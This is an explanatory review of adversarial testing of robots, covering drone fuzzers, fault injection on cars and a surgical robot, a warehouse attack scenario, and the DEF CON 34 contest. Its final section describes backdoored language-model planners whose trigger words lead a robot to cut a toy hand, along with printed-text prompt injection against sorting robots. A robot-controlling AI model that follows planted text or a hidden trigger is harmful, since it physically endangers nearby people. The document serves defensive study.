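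The oracle detects only what its rule covers. An arm that freezes halfway through every job never comes near anyone, so it would score very well, even though an attacker who wanted to stop production would have succeeded. To catch this, testers would need another rule, such as a time limit for each job. The score also ignores speed. A tool that creeps to within 0.42 metres of someone and stops gets the same −0.08 as one that swings past at that distance at full speed.

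### Searching for bad flights

Fuzzing automatically tests a program with many varied inputs. According to *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a review of software testing in robotics, testers don't need a description of how the program should behave, because they can look for crashes, timeouts and memory errors. However, a drone can fly into a wall without any of its programs crashing. The review describes two fuzzers for robots, ROZZ and RoboFuzz, which vary several kinds of input and their timing across a robot's many programs.

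Much of the early work on physical oracles involved drones. In *RVFUZZER*, Kim, Kim and colleagues varied the settings of drone-control software and treated unstable flight as the sign of a bug. They found 89 cases in which the software accepted settings it should have rejected, 87 of them previously unknown.

*PGFUZZ* (Kim, Ozmen and colleagues, 2021) replaced this single criterion with 56 rules taken from the manuals and code comments of three widely used drone-control programs, ArduPilot, PX4 and Paparazzi. The paper's tool gives each rule a score that is positive while the rule holds and negative once the drone breaks it. It then varies the settings, the operator's commands and conditions such as wind to lower the score.

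One rule lets a drone open its parachute only under certain conditions, one of which is that it isn't climbing. In the paper's worked example, the score stays at +1 for five steps because the rule can't be broken while the parachute is closed. When the parachute opens during a climb, the score drops to −0.02. A score that stays flat can't guide the search, so PGFuzz also scores each condition separately. When more throttle made the drone climb, the score for the climbing condition changed, and PGFuzz stored the input for later use. ArduPilot failed to check the condition properly, and the simulated drone crashed.

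PGFuzz found 156 bugs in 48 hours, and developers had acknowledged 106 of them when the paper appeared. Tests without the scores found 63 bugs when they varied only the inputs relevant to the rules, and 36 when they varied all inputs. Both sets contained only arithmetic errors that could crash the software. PGFuzz also found 90 software crashes, but its other 66 bugs included 20 that made the drone hit the ground, 25 that made it unstable, and 11 that were harmless, such as one that angled the camera wrongly.

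#### Newer drone tests

Tests based on a manual's rules can't catch a mistake that the manual doesn't mention. In an old ArduPilot bug, the software measured a drone's progress by a reference point that moved along the planned route. The point kept moving even when strong wind held the drone back, so the software could mark a waypoint as reached while the drone was still hundreds of metres away. *ADGFUZZ* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that starts from the source code rather than a manual. It traces how the program calculates important values and varies the inputs that seem to affect them.

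The tool, ADGFuzz, checks for three general signs of failure: the vehicle falls to the ground, it keeps moving away from its next waypoint, or its software stops sending signals for two seconds. In 24-hour runs on ArduPilot's software for quadcopters, aeroplanes and ground vehicles, it found 87 bugs, 78 of them new. Of the 87 bugs, 26 caused a fall, 15 a wrong route and 46 a software crash.

Wang and colleagues report that PGFuzz would have missed 79 of the 87. They based this on PGFuzz's published bug reports and an analysis of its rules, not on running both tools side by side. The three general oracles can also miss failures. A parachute that opens at the wrong moment would count only if the drone then fell or left its route.

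*ConTest* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a Lyapunov function from control theory as its score. This quantity, a little like energy, keeps falling as a stable system settles. If it rises, the drone may be losing stability, even if nothing has visibly gone wrong yet. ConTest uses the function both to detect bugs and to choose the next inputs. It found 253 input-validation bugs in ArduPilot and PX4, but only 58 were new.

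PGFuzz and ADGFuzz both ran the real control software with a simulated vehicle. Their results are good evidence that the bugs exist, since anyone can repeat the inputs, but the crashes happened only in the simulator.

### Waiting for the wrong moment

A fault that does nothing on an empty road can cause a crash when another car cuts in. Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, showed how much the timing matters. They tested self-driving software from NVIDIA and Baidu in simulated traffic, with a score they call the safety potential:

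safety potential = distance the car can travel without hitting anything − distance it needs to stop

A car with 90 metres of clear road that needs 70 metres to stop has a safety potential of 20 metres. In one scenario, a car travelling at 33.5 metres per second had this margin until another driver changed lanes and cut it to 2 metres. The fault injector then raised the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6, and the car could no longer stop in time.

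The team listed 98,400 possible faults, each at a particular moment in a drive. Simulating them all would have taken 615 days. Instead, they recorded golden runs and trained a statistical model of how the software's variables affect one another. For each fault, the model predicted whether the safety potential would fall from a positive value to zero or below. It selected 561 faults in less than four hours. When the team simulated those, 460 produced a hazard, all within 68 of the 7,200 moments examined.

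By contrast, 5,000 random injections over several weeks caused no hazards. Jha and colleagues give three reasons. The software recalculates its commands many times a second, so a brief error rarely lasts long enough to matter. Its filters also smooth out sudden changes. And at most moments in a drive, the vehicle has plenty of safety margin to tolerate a mistake.

The speed-up is smaller than it first appears. At about nine minutes per simulation, the average for the full list, running the 561 selected faults one at a time would take another three and a half days. The model also had to be trained on earlier runs, including some with random faults. A hazard here does not always mean a collision, because the stopping distance assumes comfortable braking and a car can usually brake harder.

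A red team that injects thousands of random faults without causing harm has learned little about what an attacker could do by waiting for one of the 68 bad moments. The attack would be harder than the experiment, though, because the injector had a complete record of each simulated drive, while an attacker would have to recognise the moment as it happened.

### Sixty-four milliseconds on a surgical robot

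Raven II is a research robot for remote surgery. A surgeon moves the controls at a console, and the robot's two arms follow. In *Targeted Attacks on Teleoperated Surgical Robots* (2016), Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues assumed that an intruder had already reached the robot's control software, and modelled two attacks as injected faults. One altered the surgeon's movements after the software had received them, and the other altered the motor commands after the software had checked them for safety. Each fault had a size and a duration.

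The team simulated thousands of injections and repeated representative ones on the real robot. The simulations came first because sudden jumps of the arms could break the robot's cables, as happened in a few cases. Small errors in the motor commands had no effect unless they lasted more than 64 milliseconds. The control loop runs every millisecond, so it corrected shorter errors before they could build up. Larger errors could move the arms sooner.

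The robot's built-in protection compares each motor command with a fixed limit. It misses any change made after the check, so it reacts only once the arm is moving wrongly. The researchers built a detector that calculates where each command would take the arm and raises an alarm before a jump of more than 1 millimetre. They compared the detector with the built-in protection in 1,925 simulated runs that altered the surgeon's movements and 1,361 that altered the motor commands.

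| Altered signal | Protection | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon's movements | Built-in checks | 53.3% | 7.7% |
| Surgeon's movements | Model-based detector | 89.8% | 12.4% |
| Motor commands | Built-in checks | 81.0% | 4.6% |
| Motor commands | Model-based detector | 99.8% | 11.8% |

Alemzadeh and colleagues report that the detector was 90% accurate on average, but average accuracy doesn't show the trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms. For altered motor commands, the new detector was only slightly more accurate than the built-in checks (92.0% versus 90.7%). It missed far fewer attacks but raised more than twice as many false alarms. If each alarm stops the robot in the middle of an operation, a surgeon may not consider that an improvement.

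#### Ten years later

In *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II*, Zhang, Afroze and colleagues (2026) asked how small a false movement can be before a detector can no longer find it without constant false alarms. They added false values to recordings of a real Raven II in normal operation. Some values jumped suddenly, some grew gradually and some were random noise.

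The researchers first measured how well their detector ranks suspicious stretches of data above normal ones. When the false values were in the reported joint position, the detector could pick out a sudden jump of 0.14 millimetres at the instrument tip. If the same kind of error grew gradually, it had to reach 1.30 millimetres before the detector could pick it out, more than the 1 millimetre the researchers consider clinically acceptable.

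However, ranking is easier than raising an alarm. The detector checks a new stretch of data every 227 milliseconds, or about 15,850 times an hour. Even if only 0.1% of those checks produced false alarms, the surgical team would get about 16 an hour. When Zhang and colleagues fixed an acceptable rate of false alarms, they found no usable threshold for any of the three patterns in the reported position. The paper's abstract describes sudden jumps of well below 1 millimetre as detectable, but in these tests that was true only of the ranking.

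Slow changes are even harder to detect. Over six hours with a 500-gram load and no attack, the reported angle of one joint drifted 0.8 degrees from its true angle because the robot's cables stretch, and the detector missed it. An hourly comparison with an extra sensor could reveal a false drift of 0.65 millimetres, though an attacker who understood the comparison could alter both signals and stay hidden.

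Because the researchers edited recordings, nobody knows how the robot would have reacted to the false values. A controller that received a false position would try to correct it, and the correction might move the arm enough for a surgeon to notice, but in autonomous surgery nobody would be watching the arm in the same way.

### False alarms and impossible faults

A test can also report a bug where there is none. PGFuzz sometimes used a simulator setting that switches off the drone's engine. The drone fell and broke a rule, but the control software was not at fault. ADGFuzz found that a drone falls if its owner sets the motors' power limit too low, but that setting is meant to limit power. Both teams removed such cases from their totals by hand, so the totals depend partly on their judgement.

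Wind can also misdirect the search. Suppose PGFuzz slows a drone's motors to make it descend, but a gust lifts it 2 metres at the same moment. The tool would record that slower motors make the drone climb, and would search in the wrong direction. Kim and colleagues therefore estimate the drone's movement without wind and sensor noise before calculating the score.

Tests can also inject faults that no attacker could cause. On Raven II, an intruder can make a joint's reported position jump instantly, because it is only a number, but Zhang and colleagues calculated that the joint itself needs 9 to 26 milliseconds to complete most of a sudden movement, however abrupt the command. A detector that recognises only instant jumps in the arm's real position would therefore perform well in a test that simulated those jumps, but miss the attack. Similarly, some of the random injections in the self-driving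 study flipped single bits inside a graphics processor. Radiation can do that, but an intruder would find it much easier to change the throttle command.

Red teams that inject faults should note the access each fault requires. In the PGFuzz study, 120 of the 156 bugs needed only a change to the drone's settings. An intruder who can change those settings could often do something cruder, such as stopping the motors. Kim and colleagues excluded such attacks because monitoring software can easily recognise and block them, whereas a harmless-looking setting might go unnoticed. That exclusion is reasonable for an attacker who wants to stay hidden, but stealth matters less to one who only needs to crash the drone once.

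### Harmless alone, dangerous together

In the scoring example, messages that arrive 0.2 seconds late reduce the closest approach to 0.6 metres, for a score of +0.10. A sensor that reads 0.2 metres too far has the same effect, since the tool starts braking 0.2 metres later. The robot passes the test with either fault alone, but the two together reduce the closest approach to 0.4 metres, for a score of −0.10.

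Using ADGFuzz, Wang and colleagues found two quadcopter settings that had no effect on the flight when they changed only one, but made the drone suddenly lose thrust and fall when they changed both. Each value was within its permitted range, so a range check on each setting would not have prevented the fall.

Of the 156 bugs PGFuzz found, 24 needed at least two kinds of input, such as a setting and a command. The true share may be higher, because combinations are much harder to find. ArduPilot had 1,366 settings, commands and environmental factors in that study, which makes about 932,000 possible pairs, even before considering different values and start times. No team can try them all, so finding no failures with single faults is only weak evidence that combinations are safe. An attacker with access to the settings can change two as easily as one, and the attack scenarios in the next section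 also combine several steps.

### What happens after the fault

In fault injection, testers introduce a fault directly, as if an attacker had already caused it. They can then see whether the robot detects the fault, how long it takes to stop and whether it can safely start again. A search for entry points doesn't test this, because it ends when the testers get in or run out of time. Fault injection provides evidence about P(harm | entry), the chance that an intruder who has got in causes harm. In *Combining Experimental and Analytical Methods for Penetration Testing of AI-Powered Robotic Systems*, Abakumov and Kharchenko recommend combining penetration tests with other methods, including fault injection, to make the assessment more complete.

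PGFuzz found some problems that a penetration test would miss. PX4's documentation described how the software should respond to certain sensor failures, but in eight cases the developers had never written the response. In some flight modes, PX4 also failed to start its emergency procedure when it lost the GPS signal. Neither problem gives an intruder access, but both would help someone jamming the signal from the ground and would be just as dangerous if the receiver broke.

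Many tests don't check whether the system can recover. In the self-driving study, 7.35% of the random injections crashed or froze the computer. Jha and colleagues expected a backup system to take over in a real car, but they did not test one. *AgriSense* (2026) reports that the controller of a virtual greenhouse robot rejected all 90 faults injected one at a time, including outdated sensor data and impossible commands. The robot also stopped safely in nine further tests during a treatment. The paper adds that these results don't show whether the robot can brake from full speed, or recover and restart.

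On the milling arm, testers could examine recovery by unfreezing the encoder while the casting is still in the air. The reading would jump to the true angle, and the controller would calculate a large error. If it tried to correct the whole error immediately, recovery could be more dangerous than the fault itself, because the arm could lurch with a heavy casting in its gripper.

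## How are complete attack scenarios tested?

An intruder with root access to a mobile robot can hurt someone only if the robot moves, its protections fail to stop it, and a person is in the way. A complete scenario test covers all of this, including the person. It can reveal dangerous combinations that separate tests of the login, brakes and scanners would miss.

### Working backwards

Testers who start from a list of known flaws tend to consider only the outcomes those flaws suggest. Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, developed a method for power grids and other critical infrastructure that starts with the outcome instead. An organisation using the method first decides which physical event it could not accept and sets a threshold for it, such as a power outage that costs more than a million dollars to repair (Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel, 2020, *CCE Phase 1*).

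The team then lists events that would cross the threshold, drawing on past accidents, natural disasters and known attacks, and removes any that nobody could cause through software. For the rest, it assumes that the attacker already has every password, physical access, expert knowledge and plenty of money. It asks what the attacker would have to do to cause the event, where in the system they would have to be, and finally how they would get there, which is where a penetration test usually begins.

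This order helps testers find choke points, which many different attacks have to pass through. Freeman and colleagues compare the possible attacks to tree branches that all lead down to the trunk. If ten ways into a robot all lead through one safety controller, testing that controller is more useful than looking for another way in.

The method can still miss an outcome that nobody imagined. It also assumes a very capable attacker who is already inside, so the team learns little about how likely an attack is. The finished scenario would be valuable to a real attacker, so the team has to decide how to protect its documents before collecting them.

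### A warehouse robot in a walkway

Suppose a warehouse uses mobile robots to move goods, and the unacceptable outcome is a robot entering a marked walkway at more than 0.3 metres per second while a person is there. The warehouse and its numbers are invented, but the protections and flaws below come from robots made by the Danish company Mobile Industrial Robots (MiR).

Four conditions have to hold at the same time. The robot's route must cross the walkway, the robot must be moving fast, its protective stop must fail to act in time, and a person must be on the walkway.

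The protective stop relies on laser scanners that monitor an area around the robot, called the protective field. MiR's support page *Field switching and Personnel detection* explains that the robot stops when the scanners detect something wider than about 70 millimetres inside the field, and stays still until the field has been clear for at least two seconds. The field is larger when the robot moves faster or carries a load. The robot determines its speed from its motor encoders. ABB describes a similar arrangement on its mobile robots.

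Researchers have found flaws that could help create several of the four conditions. CISA's *Mobile Industrial Robots Vehicles and MiR Fleet Software* lists a group that Mayoral-Vilches reported. An attacker could take control of the robot through two ROS interfaces that were open to both the wired and wireless networks. Robots shipped before June 2020 also had a default password on their safety controller, so an intruder on the robot's internal network could disable what CISA calls the emergency stop function. GCVE's record of the same flaw describes this function as the automatic stop for an object too close to the robot. According to the record, navigation would still work normally, which makes the change hard to notice before an accident.

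A later advisory, Mobile Industrial Robots' *MSA-16*, describes a flaw that let any logged-in user run operating system commands on a robot or the fleet management software. Lockheed Martin's red team found the flaw, which affected versions before 3.0.0.

| Condition | Access that could create it | Protection in between | Observation that would prove or refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The route crosses the walkway | A fleet-software account, or a connection to the robot's middleware | Forbidden areas on the map, and checks on who sends commands | From that access, send the robot to a harmless new destination in an empty area |
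| The robot moves too fast | Control of the robot's main computer | A speed limit in the safety controller | Request a speed above the limit with the wheels off the floor, and measure how fast they turn |
| The protective stop fails or acts too late | A connection to the safety controller, or to a signal it uses | A password, separate wiring, and checks on the controller's program | Try to reach the controller from the main computer, then put a test object in the robot's path and measure where it stops |
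| Someone is in the walkway | A view of the area, or knowledge of the shift times | Barriers, mirrors and warning lights | Record when people cross, and how close they are when the scanners first detect them |

If the testers show that one condition cannot be met, they have ruled out this path for an attacker with that access. An attacker with different access may still be able to create the condition another way.

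The third condition is the easiest to misjudge, because the stop can fail even when every part of it works. Suppose that the robot travels at v = 1.5 metres per second, takes t = 0.2 seconds to react, and slows by a = 1 metre per second every second:

stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2 × a) = 0.3 + 1.125 ≈ 1.43 metres

A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second can stop within a protective field of 1.6 metres. At 0.5 metres per second it needs only about 0.23 metres to stop, so it might use a field of 0.4 metres. If an intruder could make the safety system register 0.5 metres per second while the robot was moving at 1.5, the scanners would react only when a person was 0.4 metres away. The robot would travel 0.3 metres before it began to brake, and would hit the person at about 1.4 metres per second.

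None of these sources reports such an attack. It would be impossible if the encoder signals reached the safety controller over wires the intruder couldn't influence, so testers should trace those wires early.

An intruder might be able to cause a collision without defeating the protective stop, just by choosing the robot's route, speed and timing. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second can't stop in time if a worker steps out from behind a shelf one metre ahead, even with every protection intact.

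### Searching for the worst moment

Testers can use a simulator to try many such moments. They might vary when the worker steps out, how fast the worker walks, where the robot is, how heavy its load is and how late its sensor messages arrive. With five values for each variable, there are 3,125 combinations. As in fault injection, testers can use a score, such as the shortest distance between the robot and the worker during a run, to guide the search towards dangerous combinations.

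People are the hardest part to simulate, because they forget steps, hurry and change their minds. In *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation*, Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2021) searched for worker behaviour that leads to a collision. In their simulated workplace, a worker fetches parts for a robot arm while a driverless cart takes the finished ones away. The worker's normal routine has six steps, each one of four actions (walk, pick up, wait or put down). This gives 4⁶ = 4,096 sequences, but only 266 are feasible, since nobody can put down a part before picking it up. The search also varied the worker's walking speed and where on the table the worker put the part.

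The risk score is zero while the robot moves slower than a critical speed, typically 250 millimetres per second. Above that speed, the score rises towards 1 as the robot gets closer to the worker. On contact, the score becomes 1 plus the ratio of the collision force to the permitted force. Huck and colleagues counted any score above 1.7 as hazardous, meaning a collision at more than 70% of the permitted force. They had built safety flaws into the workplace so that there would be hazards to find.

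With 500 simulated runs, a guided search that concentrated on the riskiest sequences found an average of 34 hazardous behaviours, compared with 26.7 for a random search. With 300 runs, the guided search averaged 16.9 and the random search 17.2. The guided search used up to 60% of its runs to try each sequence once, so 300 runs were probably too few to try them all before it began concentrating on the riskiest.

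This search tries small departures from the normal routine first, because workers are more likely to swap two steps than to behave completely erratically. That order makes sense for accidents, but an attacker can make a particular mistake more likely. For example, a false message that the cart has stopped could lead a worker to walk in front of it. A red team should therefore also simulate what a deceived worker would do.

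A test of the walkway would need a simulated worker who can stray from the expected walking path, which this one couldn't do. *Vision-Based Human Awareness Estimation for Enhanced Safety and Efficiency of AMRs* (2026) models another important variable, where the worker is looking. In its simulated warehouse, a robot drives towards the path of a worker who turns their head while walking, and a virtual camera on the worker's head records their view. Testers could use a similar setup to compare workers who have seen the robot with workers who haven't.

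### Repeating a case on hardware

Real tests are slow, so a team can repeat only a few of the simulated cases. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) repeated some of their simulated cases in real tests of a self-driving car. The car turns right while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates in the road and then continues. They varied when the pedestrian set off, how far the pedestrian walked before hesitating, and how long the hesitation lasted.

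Researchers simulated 1,294 cases involving a car and a pedestrian. In about 2% of them, the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian, which the researchers counted as unsafe. They repeated seven selected cases on a Californian test track, with a real car and a dummy on a moving platform.

| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
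| Safe, but with settings close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The car hit the dummy in one of the unsafe runs but stayed more than 6 metres away in another run of the same case. If a case goes wrong half the time, a single run has a 1 in 2 chance of missing the problem, while four runs have only about a 1 in 16 chance of all missing it. The warehouse team should therefore repeat its chosen case several times.

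Only one of the safe cases produced a surprise. Its simulated clearance was 5.85 metres, larger than that of one of the clearly safe cases, but on the track the car once came within 1.94 metres. A team choosing cases only by their smallest clearance might have left it out, but Fremont and colleagues included it because similar settings had produced failures.

Some of the differences came from the equipment. The platform couldn't start automatically at the right moment, so someone started it by hand when a timer ran out. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not properly model a slight uphill slope. Even repeated simulations of one case produced different paths, either because the driving software varied or because of the timing of its connection to the simulator. Setting up the track took eight people half a day, and about 25 runs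 took another half day.

### The stress test at DEF CON 34

In July 2026, the security company VicOne (2026), a subsidiary of Trend Micro, announced a "Physical AI Safety Stress Test" for DEF CON 34, a hacker conference in Las Vegas that August. It was a capture-the-flag contest, in which teams score points by breaking into systems prepared by the organisers. Each team received its own digital twin of two small robots, the Reachy Mini Lite and the LeKiwi (a wheeled base with an arm), so nobody could make a live robot move dangerously.

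The challenges covered six areas:

- malicious instructions to the robot's AI model
- AI policies that someone had tampered with to change how the robot does its task
- images designed to mislead the robot's vision
- weaknesses in cloud services and programming interfaces
- weaknesses in the robot's internal communication, including ROS 2
- weaknesses in the checks that should ensure the robot runs only genuine firmware.

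The first three belong with attacks on AI planners, which the next section covers.

After the contest, which had room for 80 teams, VicOne (2026) reported that 16 teams had achieved 25 solves in total. The teams solved every core challenge at least once except an advanced embedded-systems challenge that involved cryptography and firmware flaws.

VicOne concluded that attacks on many parts of a robot can change its behaviour, and that companies should test whole systems. The advice is sensible, but the contest is weak evidence for it. The organisers chose the flaws and where in the robot to put them, so the results can't show how common such flaws are in robots on sale. A solved challenge does show that outsiders could exploit that flaw within the time allowed.

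The unsolved challenge is even harder to interpret, because its protections may have been strong, or the teams may have run out of time or preferred easier points. VicOne's announcement doesn't include how many teams tried each challenge or how long the solves took. It also gives no speeds, forces or distances, so the 25 solves aren't evidence of 25 dangerous movements.

VicOne has a commercial interest in the conclusion. Alongside the results, it released a free extension for NVIDIA's robot simulator, Isaac Sim, and presented it as a starting point for its own testing product. CTFtime, a directory of hacking contests, lists VicOne's researchers as the organisers of the robot-hacking event that hosted the test. The Robot Report's *VicOne releases free NVIDIA Isaac Sim cybersecurity extension* (2026) repeats the figures and attributes them to the company, so it doesn't provide an independent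 count.

The organisers of a contest like this could measure how much a protection helps by giving half the teams a twin with the protection and half a twin without it. They could then compare how many teams in each group caused a dangerous movement and how long they took.

### An intruder with an hour to watch

*Time-Constrained Intelligent Adversaries for Automation Vulnerability Testing* measured how much an attacker gains by choosing when and where to attack. In this 2025 study from the University of Bristol, a simulated intruder tries to spend 30, 90 or 180 seconds at one location in a building without a patrol robot visiting it. The intruder can see where all the robots are and how long ago they visited each location, but it doesn't hack them. It has 5, 20 or 60 minutes to watch them and make a single attempt.

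The intruder is a small neural network that starts every trial untrained. As it watches, it checks which points would have stayed clear long enough for an attack and learns to predict the next opening. It waits for at least half the available time. Then, once the estimated chance of another opening in time falls below 99.9%, it attacks at the next predicted opening.

The researchers tested it on 3,000 simulated hour-long patrols, 50 for each combination of four patrol strategies, three maps and five team sizes. They compared it with an intruder that picks a random time and place, and with one that knows exactly what the robots will do next, which is a theoretical upper limit.

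| Time available | Random intruder | Learning intruder | Intruder with full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 53% | 60% | 94% |
| 20 minutes | 53% | 71% | 96% |
| 60 minutes | 52% | 76% | 97% |

Given an hour, the learning intruder succeeded in about half of the cases in which a random one would have failed. Adding robots helped the defenders against both intruders, but less against the learning one. Going from one robot to 12 cut the random intruder's success rate from 82% to 25%, and the learning intruder's from 91% to 44%.

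The learning intruder did best, at 74%, against robots that patrolled unpredictably by choosing each destination at random, because these robots sometimes left large areas unvisited for a long time.

The team also recorded three real robots patrolling an office and tested the intruders on 25 stretches of the recordings, each 20 minutes long. For a 90-second attack, the learning intruder succeeded in 84% of the stretches and the random one in 72%, a difference of only three stretches. For a 30-second attack, an intruder that struck as soon as a robot left succeeded every time, while the learning one succeeded in 92%. The researchers consider the sample too small for strong conclusions.

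In both the simulated and the office tests, the intruder worked from recordings, so the robots couldn't react to it and it didn't have to hide while it watched. It also had a perfect view of every robot, which a burglar probably wouldn't have but which is fairly realistic for someone who has broken into a warehouse's fleet software. That person could watch the robots for an hour before sending one across the walkway.

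### Physics that the simulator leaves out

In the warehouse example, the robot needs 1.43 metres to stop and has a protective field of 1.6 metres. If oil on the floor halves its braking force, the braking distance doubles to 2.25 metres and the total rises to 2.55 metres. A simulator that models only a dry floor would show the robot stopping within its protective field in every run. The results could be wrong in similar ways if the simulator doesn't accurately model worn wheels, a ramp or a load that shifts when the robot brakes.

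Two simulators can also disagree about whether a scenario is safe. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) tested one pedestrian-detection system in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. Of 236 scenarios that were unsafe in Pro-SiVIC, 24 were safe in PreScan. When the comparison started from PreScan, 38 scenarios that were safe there were unsafe in Pro-SiVIC, where the system failed to detect the pedestrian. A second simulator can therefore expose some mistakes, though both might leave out the same physical detail, such as oil.

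Comparing simulated results with real tests gives better evidence. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with invented numbers. A car has near misses in 17 of 500 road tests (3.4%) and in 45 of 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The testers want 95% confidence that the two estimates agree to within 2 percentage points, but the calculation gives only about 83%. Doubling the number of simulated runs raises this to 91%, still below the target, so the testers then have to improve the simulator.

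A simulator can match the real car's failure rate and still be misleading, because the simulated car may fail in different situations. When failures are rare, a small set of real tests will usually contain none, so it can't show that the simulator is missing them. Zhao and colleagues point out that missing a real hazard can be catastrophic, while predicting one that doesn't exist may be tolerable.

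### Three hundred clean runs

Suppose that the warehouse robot completes 300 test runs without a failure. If its true chance of failing in each run is p, the chance of this happening is:

P(300 clean runs) = (1 − p)³⁰⁰

A robot that failed 1% of the time would have about a 4.9% chance of passing all 300 runs. If a robot passes them all, testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1%.

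The calculation depends on two assumptions. One is that the runs are independent. If a simulator gives the same result every time, running one case 300 times provides no more evidence than running it once. The other is that the runs are a random sample of the conditions in which the robot will work. Zhao and colleagues express the overall failure rate as a sum over the different situations:

overall failure rate = sum of (share of use × failure rate in that situation)

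Suppose that on 0.1% of the robot's trips, someone steps out at a blind corner just as it arrives. The robot hits the person in 80% of those cases and never fails otherwise. Its failure rate is then 0.001 × 0.8 = 0.08%, so it has a 79% chance of completing 300 ordinary trips without a collision. But an intruder who watches the warehouse cameras can hold the robot back until someone approaches the corner. This raises the share of such trips from 0.1% to nearly 100%, and the failure rate to nearly 80%, even though the robot still hits the person in the same 80% of these encounters.

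By the same calculation, the 5,000 harmless injections in Jha and colleagues' self-driving study would put the hazard rate for random faults below about 0.06%. Their targeted search still found hundreds of dangerous faults.

Testers can also choose the conditions. If they divide 300 runs equally among ten situations and the blind corner is one of them, it gets 30 runs, and they will almost certainly see a collision. Zhao and colleagues show that this approach finds more failures than random trips when the dangerous situation is rare in ordinary use. When the situation is common, random trips can do better because they test it more often. Dividing the runs this way also works only if someone thought to include the blind corner. To estimate the everyday failure rate, testers must weight the results for each situation by how often it occurs in ordinary use, because the corner now accounts for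 10% of the runs instead of 0.1%.

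## What changes when an AI model chooses the robot's actions?

On a conventional robot, an intruder has to change a program, a setting or a message to cause a harmful movement. If an AI model chooses the robot's actions, a sign in front of the camera or training data that somebody altered months earlier can cause the same movement, even if the rest of the software is working as intended.

### A plan or a movement

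Some robots use a language model as a planner. If someone asks a kitchen robot to cut an apple, the model writes a list of steps: find the apple, put it on the cutting board, find the knife, grab the knife, cut the apple. Ordinary programs then carry out each step. They locate the apple and work out a path and joint angles, and the controller drives the motors as it does on the milling arm. The planner can only combine actions that the robot has programs for.

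A vision-language-action model, or VLA, replaces most of that chain. It takes camera images and an instruction and directly produces the arm's next small movement. The ordinary control loop below it still turns each requested movement into motor current, but there is no written plan to check first. Such a model may also be unable to refuse in words. ČT24's *„Probodni, co není chleba.“ AI vícekrát poslechla, robot „útočil“ na panenku* reports that MolmoAct2, from the research institute Ai2, can only act or fail to act.

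Language models can also command a robot's motors directly. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) had them control several robots at different levels, from direct motor commands to more abstract instructions. Testers need to know which level a model works at, because a model that commands motors directly skips any checks in the programs it replaces.

### No software flaw needed

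A backdoor is behaviour that someone trains into a model and that stays hidden until a trigger appears, such as a word or an object. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey, describes an altered vision model that rewrites the user's task when a particular object comes into view. In *Silent Sabotage* (2026), the trigger is the robot's own sequence of recent actions, so a filter on instructions and images would miss it. Tests of this attack on real Unitree robots are still to come. Le Fil Robotique's *DropVLA* (2026) describes a backdoor in a VLA that forces one chosen action, such as opening the gripper, which could make the milling arm drop a casting.

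An unaltered model can also mistake text it sees for an instruction. In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) placed printed text within view of sorting robots. They tested 20 texts in three layouts, with three phrasings of the user's command. An attacker needs only to put a printed sheet where the robot will see it. A warning in the model's instructions was 75–100% effective, depending on the model, and a second verification stage was 85–100% effective. Hiding all text from the model stopped every attack, but that wouldn't suit a robot that has to read labels.

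UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI enabled robots* (2026) describes similar attacks on self-driving cars and on drones searching for something or making an emergency landing. The researchers used generative AI to choose the most effective wording for the misleading text.

A model may interpret the scene and the instruction correctly and still do harm. GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* gives the example of hot water, which is fine to pour into a mug but not onto someone's hand. A robot therefore has to take into account what is in the room, whereas a chatbot can refuse a request for bomb-making instructions wherever it comes from.

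### A hand instead of an apple

*MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on robot planners and a defence. A team from Binghamton University presented the work at IROS 2026, a large robotics conference. The attack assumes that a robot uses a general language model on a central server, and that a small set of extra parameters adapts the model to a particular job, such as kitchen work. The attacker trains those parameters on a mixture of normal and poisoned examples, without changing the central model. The planner then works normally until a trigger word appears in an instruction.

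The attacker must supply the training data or have access to the training, and someone must later get the trigger word into an instruction. The attacker doesn't need access to the robot's hardware. According to Gadget's *Secret trigger words can make robots dangerous*, team member Adnan Siraj Rakin said the attacker needs to know only the application and the model's architecture. The paper assumes more, including access to the model's weights (its learned parameters) during training. Anyone can download the weights of the open models in the study, but a proprietary model's weights would be harder to get. Rakin's broader concern is realistic because many robot companies use models trained by others.

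The team tested two triggers on each of seven open models and reported success rates of 97.3% to 100%. These figures are the average share of the malicious steps (find the knife, grab the knife, cut the hand) that appeared in the plan. A plan that ended after grabbing the knife would score 67%. At the lowest reported rate, 97.3%, up to about 8% of the plans could have lacked the cut.

Without a trigger, the plans were 99.4–100% free of harmful steps. On six household tasks in a simulator, the altered planners' average success rate was 2 to 7 percentage points higher than the clean planners'. Results on individual tasks varied much more. For example, one model's success rate at petting a cat fell from 76.9% to 49.2%, but an owner would notice the drop only by comparing the planner with a clean version.

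The team's physical demonstration used a Universal Robots arm on a wheeled base, with a toy knife and a toy hand. They asked the robot to serve an apple and added a trigger word. The robot put the apple on the cutting board, picked up the knife and cut the hand. This shows that a real robot can carry out such a plan, but the team doesn't report a success rate for physical trials or the speed and force of the cut. The title of DeGeurin's *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* (2026) goes further than the evidence. The attack also relied on a cutting program that accepted a hand as its target, and one limited to food would have rejected the last step.

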